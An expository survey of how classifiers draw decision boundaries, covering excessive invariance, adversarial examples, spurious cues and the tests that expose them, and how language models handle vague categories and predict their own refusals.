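A gradient shows which input changes affect a network's output, but not which ones should. A CIFAR-10 classifier maps 3,072 numbers to ten logits, and the gaps between those logits can vary in only nine independent ways. At every image, at least 3,063 independent directions therefore leave all the gaps unchanged for very small steps. This is harmless if those directions only shift the background, but it is a fault, called excessive invariance, if they turn one object into another.

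Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the fault in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They used a network that can run in reverse and has as many outputs as inputs. The classifier uses a few outputs as logits and ignores the rest. The team combined one image's logits with another image's ignored outputs and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. The ignored outputs therefore contained nearly everything that people would use to recognise the object.

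Adversarial training can make this worse. It usually assumes that no change below a certain size alters the true category, which is false if the size is set too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving each value by at most 0.5 can turn any digit plain grey, so a network that withstood all such changes would have to give every digit the same answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found the problem at smaller sizes. They altered MNIST digits until people read them as different digits, but stayed within the range where robust networks keep their original answers, in some cases provably. Those answers were wrong for the altered digits.

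Feather, Leclerc and colleagues measured invariance layer by layer in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity as a natural one at a chosen layer. The team made metamers by adjusting noise until the activity matched, then asked people what they saw or heard. People recognised few metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks, although each network put its own metamers in the same category as the originals. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so many of the invariances were specific to one network. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images.

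Adversarial training makes a network's invariances more like people's overall, but it makes the network too invariant when the permitted alterations are large enough to change the category.

### How long a label persists

Bell and colleagues use persistence to measure how much room lies on the other side of the boundary, which the direction to it doesn't tell us. They add normally distributed noise to a point and find the largest standard deviation σ up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies keep the point's label. They compute this for natural images, adversarial examples and points on straight paths between them.

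For a point at distance d from a single flat boundary, 30% of copies cross when σ is 1.9d, so persistence would fall steadily to zero along the path to the boundary and rise at the same rate beyond it. Bell and colleagues instead report an inconsistency where paths from natural to adversarial images cross the boundary. They also report significantly lower persistence for adversarial examples than for natural images on MNIST and ImageNet. The behaviour along the path is better evidence that adversarial regions are narrow than the low persistence is, since many attacks stop just across the boundary, where persistence would be low even if the boundary were flat.

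Not all adversarial examples are fragile. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples with changes of up to 16/255, then randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured them. Standard adversarial examples kept their new label 95.1% of the time, but those built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and went back to the original label 85.7% of the time. Labels that rest on brittle features can therefore be much more stable than labels that rest on a quirk, and about as stable as ordinary ones, at least under the kinds of change used in training.

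### Has the network learned the wrong concept?

The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* and the comments below it contain three answers to this question. The most pessimistic is that a network trained to recognise birds has learned a "squiggly alien set" of images that merely overlaps with the set of bird images. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected in 2018 that gradient descent would always leave such squiggles for a powerful search to find.

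The relabelling test and the metamers support this view for ordinary networks, because a network that can learn much of its concept of a dog from pictures of other things hardly seems to have people's concept. But the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that neural networks can do better. Their robust and ordinary networks had the same architecture, yet only the changes found using the robust ones worked on people. The post takes this as a sign that the squiggles can be removed. One commenter objects that adversarial training only suppresses particular features, and that it requires someone to specify in advance what an attacker may do. The over-robust MNIST networks show what can happen when that specification is wrong.

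A milder view is that a network learns the centre of a category correctly and gets only the edge wrong. In the post, Paul Christiano suggests that classifying every altered image correctly just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. Nakkiran built an example that fits the milder view, using all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and giving 10% of the training images wrong labels. After one pass through the data, a network had learned a robust boundary. Once it had also fitted the wrong labels, changing each pixel value by 0.01 was enough to flip its classification of almost every test image, although a simple rule would have withstood changes of 0.9.

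Brittle features fit the milder view less well. In the example with two readings, the brittle one supplies half the evidence for a typical B, so the network depends on it as much at the centre of the category as at the edge. Metamers are also a problem for this view, because in a late layer they look just like a typical photograph.

Another commenter doubts that many real categories have a smooth edge to learn. Whether a business plan will be profitable may depend on tiny details, much as the starting point of Newton's method (a procedure for solving equations by repeated approximation) determines which solution it reaches. For the equation z³ = 1, the regions of starting points that lead to the three solutions have fractal borders, which stay intricate at any magnification. Someone points out in reply that a boundary needn't be smooth to exist or be learnable, and that the worry is about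 artificial plans on which a good approximation fails.

Ragged categories can't explain the standard adversarial examples. People see an obvious dog before and after the alteration, so the image isn't near an edge of the human category. Gilmer and colleagues also found errors close to most points on two concentric spheres, where the correct boundary is smooth. The commenter's view is more plausible for categories that depend on an outcome, such as profit, than for categories that people recognise at a glance.

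The same commenter proposed mixing the prompts "a horse", "a salad bowl" and "a mountain" in various proportions, generating an image from each mixture with the same starting noise, and mapping how a classifier labels the images. The duck-rabbit experiment by Hu and colleagues came close to this and produced smooth curves for both people and networks. But it used few mixtures and pooled the starting points, which would hide any fine structure. Testing for a ragged edge would require one fixed starting point and many closely spaced mixtures, with both people and classifiers labelling the images.

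## How can tests near the boundary expose a spurious concept?

A classifier that depends on a spurious feature can pass an ordinary test, because the test images usually contain the same feature as the training images. The dependence becomes visible when the real evidence is weak, so the most sensitive tests use inputs near the boundary and change only the suspected feature.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list some known cases. One network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A third diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays using markers that differed between hospitals. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.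 Unlike the noise-like brittle features of the previous section, these cues are often plainly visible.

### A cue that moves the boundary

Let c be the measurement from the example of objects A and B, with its original variance of 1. Add a spurious cue b, which is +1 if the object carries a certain sticker and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose a classifier's gap between the logits of B and A is

g = 2c + b

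The classifier outputs B when g is positive, so its boundary is at c = −0.5 for objects with the sticker and at c = +0.5 for objects without it. Between these values, the sticker alone determines the output. For example, the classifier labels an object at c = 0.3 as B with the sticker and as A without it. Outside this range, the sticker affects only the confidence. At c = 2, confidence is 0.99 with the sticker and 0.95 without it.

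Ordinary training can produce this classifier. If the sticker matches the category for 73% of the training objects (present on a B, absent from an A), it shifts the gap by log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, and 2c + b is the best possible rule for such data. On a test with similar data, relying on the sticker raises accuracy to 86.8%, from 84.1% for a classifier that ignores it. Accuracy falls to 81.2% if the sticker is no longer related to the category, and to 75.7% if the relation reverses. On a test with only clear objects, with c below −0.5 for A and above +0.5 for B, the classifier scores 100% regardless of the stickers.

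For a gap of αc + βb, the cue moves the boundary by 2β/α, which is 1 in this example. Multiplying all the logits by five leaves the shift unchanged, so excessive confidence doesn't distort it. To measure the shift, an experimenter can run the same continuum from A to B with and without the cue, fit a psychometric function to each set of answers, and compare the points where A and B are equally likely to be chosen. The experimenter must be able to vary the real evidence gradually without changing the cue, which is hard with photographs. Most published tests are easier to carry out but measure the shift only indirectly.

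### Comparing groups

The simplest test edits nothing. It sorts the test inputs by category and by whether the cue is present, then reports accuracy for each group. For the classifier above, the result is:

| Category | With the sticker | Without the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 93% |
| B | 93% | 69% |

A classifier that used only c would score 84% in all four groups. The overall accuracy of 86.8% hides the two weak groups because they contain only 27% of the objects.

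The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020. They pasted cut-out birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier that depends on the background does badly on waterbirds in front of land and landbirds in front of water.

The stronger the spurious relation, the fewer images can reveal it. If the cue matches the category in 98% of images, a balanced set of 1,000 contains about ten images from each mismatched group. An accuracy of 70% measured on ten images has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity makes validation data unreliable for choosing between models. Testing also requires knowing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, a method that clusters maps of the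 pixels that influenced each answer, but it worked poorly on complex cues and very small groups.

### Setting cues against each other

Cue-conflict tests use images in which two cues point to different categories. In the standard version, from 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the design: 1,280 images in 16 categories, made from 160 images that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

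shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

People mostly followed shape, but *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that a standard ResNet-50 typically follows texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

These percentages depend heavily on how strong each cue is in the images. The classifier with the gap 2c + b would follow the sticker in every conflict where the real evidence has a strength of 0.4, and in none where the strength is 0.6. *Visual Anagrams* found a similar effect in the standard images, where texture fills the background as well as the object. Removing the background texture raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training them on images with altered textures had.

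Kim and colleagues found further problems with the standard images and their scoring. When 88 people tried to name the cues in the images, their agreement (measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance) was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. The scoring also restricts networks to the 16 categories. With that restriction, ordinary convolutional networks identified the shape correctly in 20% of images and the texture in 30%, which gives a shape bias of 0.40. With all their categories available, the figures were 4% and 21%, which gives a shape bias of 0.16. Shape bias also doesn't measure overall accuracy, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

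The replacement test uses 6,000 images that each show only a shape or only a texture, and it measures how high the network ranks the correct category among all its categories. ResNet-50's texture bias score fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one, which indicates practically no bias. Adversarial training greatly increased shape bias on the old test but had no significant effect on the new one. Six larger models, three from OpenCLIP and three from DINOv2, were all biased toward shape.

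The new images are much easier to recognise, but they don't test quite the same thing. The shapes come from ten categories, such as clocks, and the textures from ten others, such as strawberries, so one score may be higher because its categories are easier. Recognising a cue on its own also doesn't show which cue a classifier follows when two disagree.

Whichever test is used, a network's preference for texture or shape depends on its training and on the object shown. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks mostly followed texture when the two conflicted, while networks trained with guidance from text relied more on shape. Chang Ortega and colleagues found that the preference varied considerably from one object to another.

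Written words can be an even stronger cue than texture. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test using a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" across it. Asked to name the animal they saw, six of seven models answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese. A line drawing gives little visual evidence, so a photograph of a cat might produce a different result. Varying the realism of the picture, with and without the word, would show how much visual evidence it takes to outweigh the text.

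### Removing one cue at a time

A network may classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still rely on shape to recognise ordinary photographs. Researchers measure this reliance by weakening one cue and seeing how much accuracy drops. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this for shape, texture and colour in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, and concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape.

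Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the larger drop may simply come from the more destructive alteration. They used blur to weaken texture and a wavy distortion to weaken shape, and tried to match the damage. For each setting, they calculated

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

where J is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, measured on hand-designed image features. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which suggests that they depend more on texture.

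This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but the matching is open to doubt because blur also affects shape. At a typical setting, blur reduced one of the two shape measures to 0.57 of its original value, while distortion left both texture measures at about 0.81. The damage score also has a weakness, because Jiang and colleagues chose the feature space that best separates 800 clean images, using up to 512 dimensions, and then measured J_clean on the same images. With that many dimensions, a linear rule can almost always separate 800 images into two groups, even if the labels are random. Part of the measured damage may therefore be the loss of this artificial separation rather than the loss of real information about the category.

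### Changing an image until the answer changes

The tests described so far require someone to suspect a cue in advance. Counterfactual images can reveal cues that no one suspected. A program alters an image until the classifier's answer changes, and a person then looks at what the program altered.

In the sticker example, an object at c = 0.2 with a sticker has a gap of 1.4. Lowering c by 0.7 or b by 1.4 would bring it to the boundary. Removing the sticker lowers b by 2, which is enough to change the answer. At c = 1 the gap is 3, so removing the sticker doesn't change the answer. Only objects near the boundary have a counterfactual that changes the cue alone. The shortest route to the boundary changes c and b together, so a program that looks for the smallest alteration will change the real evidence along with the cue.

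Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, avoid this mixture by changing one feature at a time. Their program, DiDAE, converts a photograph into a list of numbers z with CLIP. An existing dictionary supplies 6,144 directions v_k in this space, each meant to represent one visual feature. The program approximates the classifier's gap by a linear function P(z) with weights w. Along direction k, the boundary is then at a distance of

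δ = −P(z) / (w · v_k)

If that point lies within the range found in real images, the program moves the feature to the end of its range, and an image generator turns the result back into a picture. A change counts only if the real classifier classifies the new picture differently and a check with CLIP confirms that the intended feature moved in the right direction.

To check their method, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on photographs selected so that a jet of water revealed the class. The water jet came first in the list of features. The linear approximation predicted 444 changed answers for it, of which 109 occurred in the generated pictures and 92 passed both checks. For a feature labelled "hertfordshire", only 4 of 309 predicted changes passed. Relying on these predictions without generating and classifying the images would therefore have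 been badly misleading.

They also tested a classifier for freight cars and passenger cars, built on the recent vision model DINOv3 and trained on unmodified ImageNet photographs. Rail tracks ranked second, with 40 confirmed changes, and graffiti third. The classifier often called a picture of an empty track a freight car. Graffiti was already a known spurious feature of the freight car category, but the finding about tracks was new.

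However, the shortcut rarely mattered on real photographs. The classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Further training on the counterfactuals raised the average accuracy of the four groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, but classifying just one more freight car with tracks correctly would raise that average by 0.9 points. The evidence is stronger for the planted water jet, where accuracy on images without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%.

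### What a generated edit really changes

The edits do not reliably isolate the labeled feature. Bender and colleagues report that changing the "tracks" feature often recomposed the whole scene, so the tracks may not be the only reason for a changed answer. The generator can also add associations from its training photographs. If those mostly show freight cars on long, straight tracks, it may make a car look more like a freight car whenever it adds such a track, and a person comparing the pictures could miss that change.

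An edit can change the answers of several networks and still mean nothing to people, as the experiments on brittle features showed. On portraits classified by hair colour, an older method called SCE made edits that changed the answer and carried over to another network for 96.5% of images, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. But SCE often did this by painting masks and textures over the face.

Simple edits are easier to interpret. *DocVCE* (2025) generated counterfactuals for a classifier of scanned documents, and in some cases adding or removing an identification number alone changed the predicted type. Earlier work had found the same dependence by a different method, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the generator.

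### Looking for patterns in generated boundary cases

Another approach is to generate many images on the boundary and look for what they have in common. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues trained an image generator to produce realistic images that leave a given two-category classifier undecided. They generated 15,000 images for each task and kept those with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6. They grouped these images by their features in the classifier's last hidden layer and picked the most central image of each group.

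For a small network that distinguished 7 from 1, all the selected images lacked part of the top stroke of the 7. This is reassuring because people also use the top stroke to tell the two digits apart. If the images had shared a smudge in one corner, that would have suggested a spurious cue.

The method needs a comparison with generated images farther from the boundary, because a flaw shared by the images near it might come from the generator. The filter also removed 86% of the images on average, and the remaining ones were much less realistic by a standard measure. A pattern found in them may be weak evidence about the doubtful cases the classifier handles in practice.

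### Small edits to texts

For text, people can make the edits themselves. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which experts build by making small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct label. They built these sets for ten language datasets and found that models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals.

Suppose a classifier of film reviews has learned to associate a certain director's name with praise. Changing "the acting was superb" to "the acting was dull" reverses the real evidence but keeps the name. In the earlier example's terms, the two reviews might have c = +0.4 and c = −0.4, both with b = +1. The gaps are 1.8 and 0.2, so the classifier calls both reviews positive and is right about only one. A classifier that used only the name would score 50% on such pairs but never get both reviews in a pair right. The share of sets that a classifier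 gets entirely right is therefore more informative than its average accuracy.

Contrast sets avoid the biases of an image generator, but they can reflect the habits of their human editors. If editors usually reverse a review's sentiment by inserting "not", the test mainly measures how a classifier handles that word.

### Testing for a concept inside the network

A concept activation vector represents a concept, such as stripes, as a direction in one of the network's layers. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. The experimenter passes some striped images and some random ones through the network, records the layer's activity, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v is perpendicular to that classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. The sensitivity of category k to the concept on input x is the directional derivative

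S(x) = ∇f_k(h(x)) · v

where h(x) is the layer's activity and f_k turns that activity into the logit of category k. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of images in category k for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means that the concept nearly always raises the logit, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

The TCAV score is the fraction of objects for which the sensitivity to a concept is positive, regardless of how large that sensitivity is. In the gap 2c + b, the sensitivity to the sticker is 1 for every object, so the score is 1. If the gap were 2c + 0.01b, the score would still be 1, although the sticker would move the boundary by only 0.01. A high score can therefore flag a cue that rarely changes the classifier's answer.

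Counting signs also makes the TCAV score unstable. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because the sign of the measured sensitivity S(x) keeps changing between runs for images whose true sensitivity is close to zero. The problem is extreme in the last hidden layer, where the gradient of a logit is the same for every image. The score can then only be 0 or 1, and for an irrelevant concept it may switch between them from run to run.

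Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images into several sets and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that smaller sets make each vector noisier. They replace the count of positive signs with the average of Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and α sets the steepness. With α = 1, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.504 and 0.496 instead of 1 and 0, and a sensitivity of 1 counts as 0.84, so the score keeps some information about size that the count discards. They prove that, if the vectors are normally distributed and α is chosen suitably, a single vector made from all the images gives the same average score as the divided method, with no more variance.

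A stable score can still measure the wrong concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that vectors for the same concept can have different effects in different layers, and that a vector may represent stripes only in one part of the image. A vector may also mix the intended concept with a related one, which is a particular problem for spurious cues because, by definition, they occur alongside the real evidence. If the vector for "sticker" also points slightly towards higher c, a classifier with the gap 2c gets a TCAV score of 1 for stickers even though it ignores them. In a study of melanoma, they found that such mixtures made the results impossible to interpret, and that the choice of comparison images could substantially change a vector's meaning.

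Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, builds the direction from the examples nearest to the border between two concepts. His method looks for pairs of activity patterns, a₊ from one concept and a₋ from the other, that lie closest across the border, and computes

n = (a₊ − a₋) / ‖a₊ − a₋‖

for each pair. It then finds the vector that best matches all these directions. Walker measured how strongly each vector influenced a category's logit by averaging the directional derivative over the examples of the target concept. In a small network trained on MNIST, with the digits as concepts, the boundary vectors raised the target digit's logit more than ordinary concept vectors did for almost every pair of digits. They also needed smaller changes to turn a 0 into a 2.

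These concepts were the network's own categories, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find a spurious cue. Testing that would require concepts like "tracks" and "no tracks". In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the number of border pairs shrank in later layers, so the vector there depends on fewer examples. Walker considers the drop a useful sign of the boundary's shape, but it could also make the vector less reliable.

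### Deciding what counts as spurious

None of these methods can determine whether a cue is spurious. In the DiDAE study, the first author made that judgement for the ImageNet classifiers. He counted the water jet as spurious, which is reasonable because a fireboat with its pumps off is still a fireboat. But fireboats are built to spray water, so someone else might accept the jet as evidence when the boat itself is hard to see.

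The same cue can be legitimate in one task and spurious in another. Burgert and colleagues found that medical networks depend especially on colour. The colour of a skin lesion can indicate disease, but the colour of a tissue sample may come from the laboratory's stain. Delzer and Bender describe networks that "detected" cancer from these staining patterns.

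## Do language models draw sharp lines through vague categories?

Language models often give clear-cut answers about vague categories, but some of that sharpness comes from how researchers collect the answers. A model's internal activity can reflect how divided people are about a case even when the probabilities it assigns to sentences do not. Chatbots constantly apply the category "harmful request". One study found almost no requests that a model refuses about half the time, but its design made such requests very hard to detect.

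### How a language model acts as a classifier

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every possible token and turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, so it is a classifier whose categories are the possible next tokens. If someone asks the model whether a bookend is furniture, the relevant categories are "yes" and "no", and researchers can read their probabilities directly.

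Researchers can also collect many answers and count them. The software that draws the answers first divides the logits by a temperature T, as in temperature scaling. If the logit for "yes" exceeds the one for "no" by g, then, leaving all other tokens aside,

share of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 1, the model answers "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. A lower temperature therefore makes the answers switch more abruptly at the same boundary. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, each run may end in a nearly certain "yes" or "no", and the uncertainty then appears only as disagreement between runs.

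A third method uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activity in one of the model's layers rather than on its answers. The classifier used to compute a concept activation vector is one example. The probe's boundary depends partly on the labelled examples that the researchers chose. The probe can also pick up information that hardly affects what the model writes.

These methods can give different results for the same model. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) asked 203 people to use a slider to rate how accurately statements such as "There are many horses" described photographs of 2 to 100 objects. The average rating for "many" rose gradually with the number of objects. For LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images and text, people's ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the probability of producing the "many" sentence and 0.35 with the probability of picking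 it from a list. For another model, Molmo, the correlations were −0.17 and 0.28.

Wong and colleagues also asked the models to rate the statements from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Most ratings were close to 0 or 100. A model may therefore give a sharp judgement when asked for a graded one, even if its answer probabilities change gradually.

Random sampling can't add gradations that a model's answers lack. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku converts vague intensity words into numbers and found that the model kept coarse differences between the words but lost the finer ones. A higher temperature spread the numbers out without restoring the finer differences.

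### Typicality inside models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with human categories from the classic experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, using 1,049 items in 34 categories. They clustered the items by the list of numbers that represents each one inside a model, with as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The typical score was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60, as high as models a hundred times its size.

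Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories. But their test mostly checks whether models group chairs with tables rather than with robins. It treats every item as a member of its listed category, so it can't show how a model handles items whose category people disagree about, such as bookends. The scores are also uncertain. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for the models' input layers, while the appendix lists scores of 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B.

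To test typicality, they ranked the items in each category by how similar their representations were to that of the category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. At the input layer, the rank correlation was 0.12 to 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B, depending on the dataset, and 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did better than both, at 0.35 to 0.44. Noise in the human ratings can't explain such low correlations, since Rosch's averages were very stable.

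The choice of measure may explain some of it. Word2Vec represents related words by similar lists of numbers, whereas a large language model computes much of a word's meaning in later layers, and nothing in its training requires "robin" to lie especially close to "bird". *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) got better results with a different method, using a language model's representations to predict how people rate members of a category on particular features. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at above 0.5 for 47 of 52 category-feature pairs, even without the items that had extreme values.

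Models' answers can also exaggerate typicality. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a single member of various categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and when a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it chose mustard 91% of the time. In 18 of 20 categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. But the test only measures which member a model names first, so a model that always names an oak might still judge a palm correctly.

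Models and people mostly disagree about which everyday events are typical. *Hey, guess what* (2026) measured their agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both kinds of question (0.43 and 0.51).

### Predicting where people disagree

Whether an event is possible can also be a matter of degree. Chilling a drink with ice is commonplace, doing it with snow is unusual, and doing it with fire is impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that the probabilities 35 language models assign to sentences don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. A sentence's probability also depends on its wording, so a strange event described in common words can get a higher probability than an ordinary event described in rare ones.

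In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded models' internal activity at the final full stop of paired sentences from different categories, such as a probable event and an impossible one. They subtracted one recording from the other in each pair and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction for that distinction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories in new sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better.

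They then tested whether the directions also reflect human disagreement. They trained a logistic regression to predict the share of people who chose each category from a sentence's position along three of the directions. For each sentence, they fitted the regression to all the others and then predicted the shares for the one left out. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B, where people judged whether each event was possible.

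| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The internal directions place five days between five hours and five years, while sentence probability hardly distinguishes the three. Lepori and colleagues also used entropy to measure the spread of people's answers, and across the full datasets the directions predicted that spread better than sentence probability did.

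The comparison slightly favours the directions, because they give the regression three numbers per sentence and sentence probability gives it only one. But three random directions also did worse, as did three directions of greatest overall variation, so the extra numbers don't account for the whole advantage. The regression also learned from human answers, including answers to close variants of the sentence it was predicting. The models therefore contain information about where people disagree, but turning it into predicted shares required human data. Lepori and colleagues did not test whether the models would express similar doubt if asked.

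### When "neither" is an option

A model offered a third answer won't necessarily use it. Many linguists hold that if three of five patients improved, "the patients improved" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for "the patients didn't improve". "All the patients improved", by contrast, is false. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios of this kind and gave seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the options "true", "false" and "neither".

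The models were nearly perfect on sentences with "all" and on groups whose members were all alike. For mixed groups, they answered "neither" to the positive sentence 40% of the time and to the negative one 8%. No model answered "neither" to both sentences in more than 15% of the scenarios.

The instructions may have contributed, since they told the model to act as a strict logician. Explaining the linguistic rule had opposite effects on different models. With the explanation, Yi-1.5 answered "neither" to both sentences in 56% of scenarios, while Llama 3.1 8B answered "false" to both in 99%. Results from such small models are also weak evidence about the leading ones. Nakshbandi and colleagues cite earlier experiments with adults for the human pattern, but had no human answers to their own scenarios for comparison.

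### Predicting one's own refusals

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear limits, from ambiguity, where a word has several meanings. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and vague because each of these has borderline cases. A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests must still respond in some way to every request, including the unclear ones.

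For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote or collected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request had three wordings. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received it in a new conversation. Gondil grouped the requests by how often the model actually refused them. The table gives the share of correct predictions in each group. The last column gives the best score a model could get by making the same prediction for all three wordings.

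| Actual refusal rate | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B | Best score with one prediction per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% | 100% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% | 67% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% | 67% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy falls from 98.8% on requests it consistently answers to 77.8% on those it usually answers. Much of this drop is unavoidable. With three wordings per request, a refusal rate between 20% and 40% means the model refused one wording and answered two, so making the same prediction for all three gets at least one wrong. Both Claude models did better than that limit, so their predictions depended partly on the wording. But each model had only 32 to 38 of these requests, so the advantage amounts to a few answers per group.

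Gondil also reports a large drop in d′, a measure of how well predictions separate refusals from answers:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. d′ is calculated from these two rates, and guessing gives a d′ of zero. GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 in the lowest group to 0.51 in the next.

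But a model that answered all three wordings of every request in the lowest group refused none of them, so it has no hit rate there. A common fix is to set the missing rate to one half, for which Φ⁻¹ is zero. GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate of 3.6% would then give a d′ of 1.80, almost exactly the reported figure. If the figure was calculated this way, it reflects only the false alarms, and comparing it with the next group's d′ gives little evidence about whether sensitivity fell.

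### Is the middle really empty?

Gondil found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models either almost always comply or almost always refuse, with fairly sharp transitions. But three answers per request can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so no request would fall in that range even if a model had a 50% chance of refusing every one.

A rate of 50% is possible only with an even number of answers. The study has 3,754 data points, but 300 requests, three wordings and four models would give only 3,600. A few requests may therefore have had extra answers, which could explain the one exception.

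The number of mixed requests is better evidence. If a model refuses each wording independently with probability p, the three answers will be mixed with probability

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

The chance that a request gets mixed answers is 75% when p is one half. The average refusal rate was 57% for the 50 requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful". If the probability were 57% for each of them, about 37 would get mixed answers, which is within the range of 32 to 38 that the Claude models had across all 300 requests. The same counts could therefore come from a model that might refuse or comply with any request at that level, or from one that responds consistently to most of them but has a sharp boundary that falls between some of the wordings.

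Repeating each wording 20 times would distinguish a sharp boundary from indecision. A sharp boundary would put the rate of each answer near 0% or 100% for every wording, while indecision would give rates in between, unless the temperature was so low that the model gave the same answer every time.

The selection of requests also matters. Models refused the 100 requests labelled "borderline" only 0.3% of the time, so they treated these requests as clearly acceptable. Few requests in the set may have been near the models' own boundaries.

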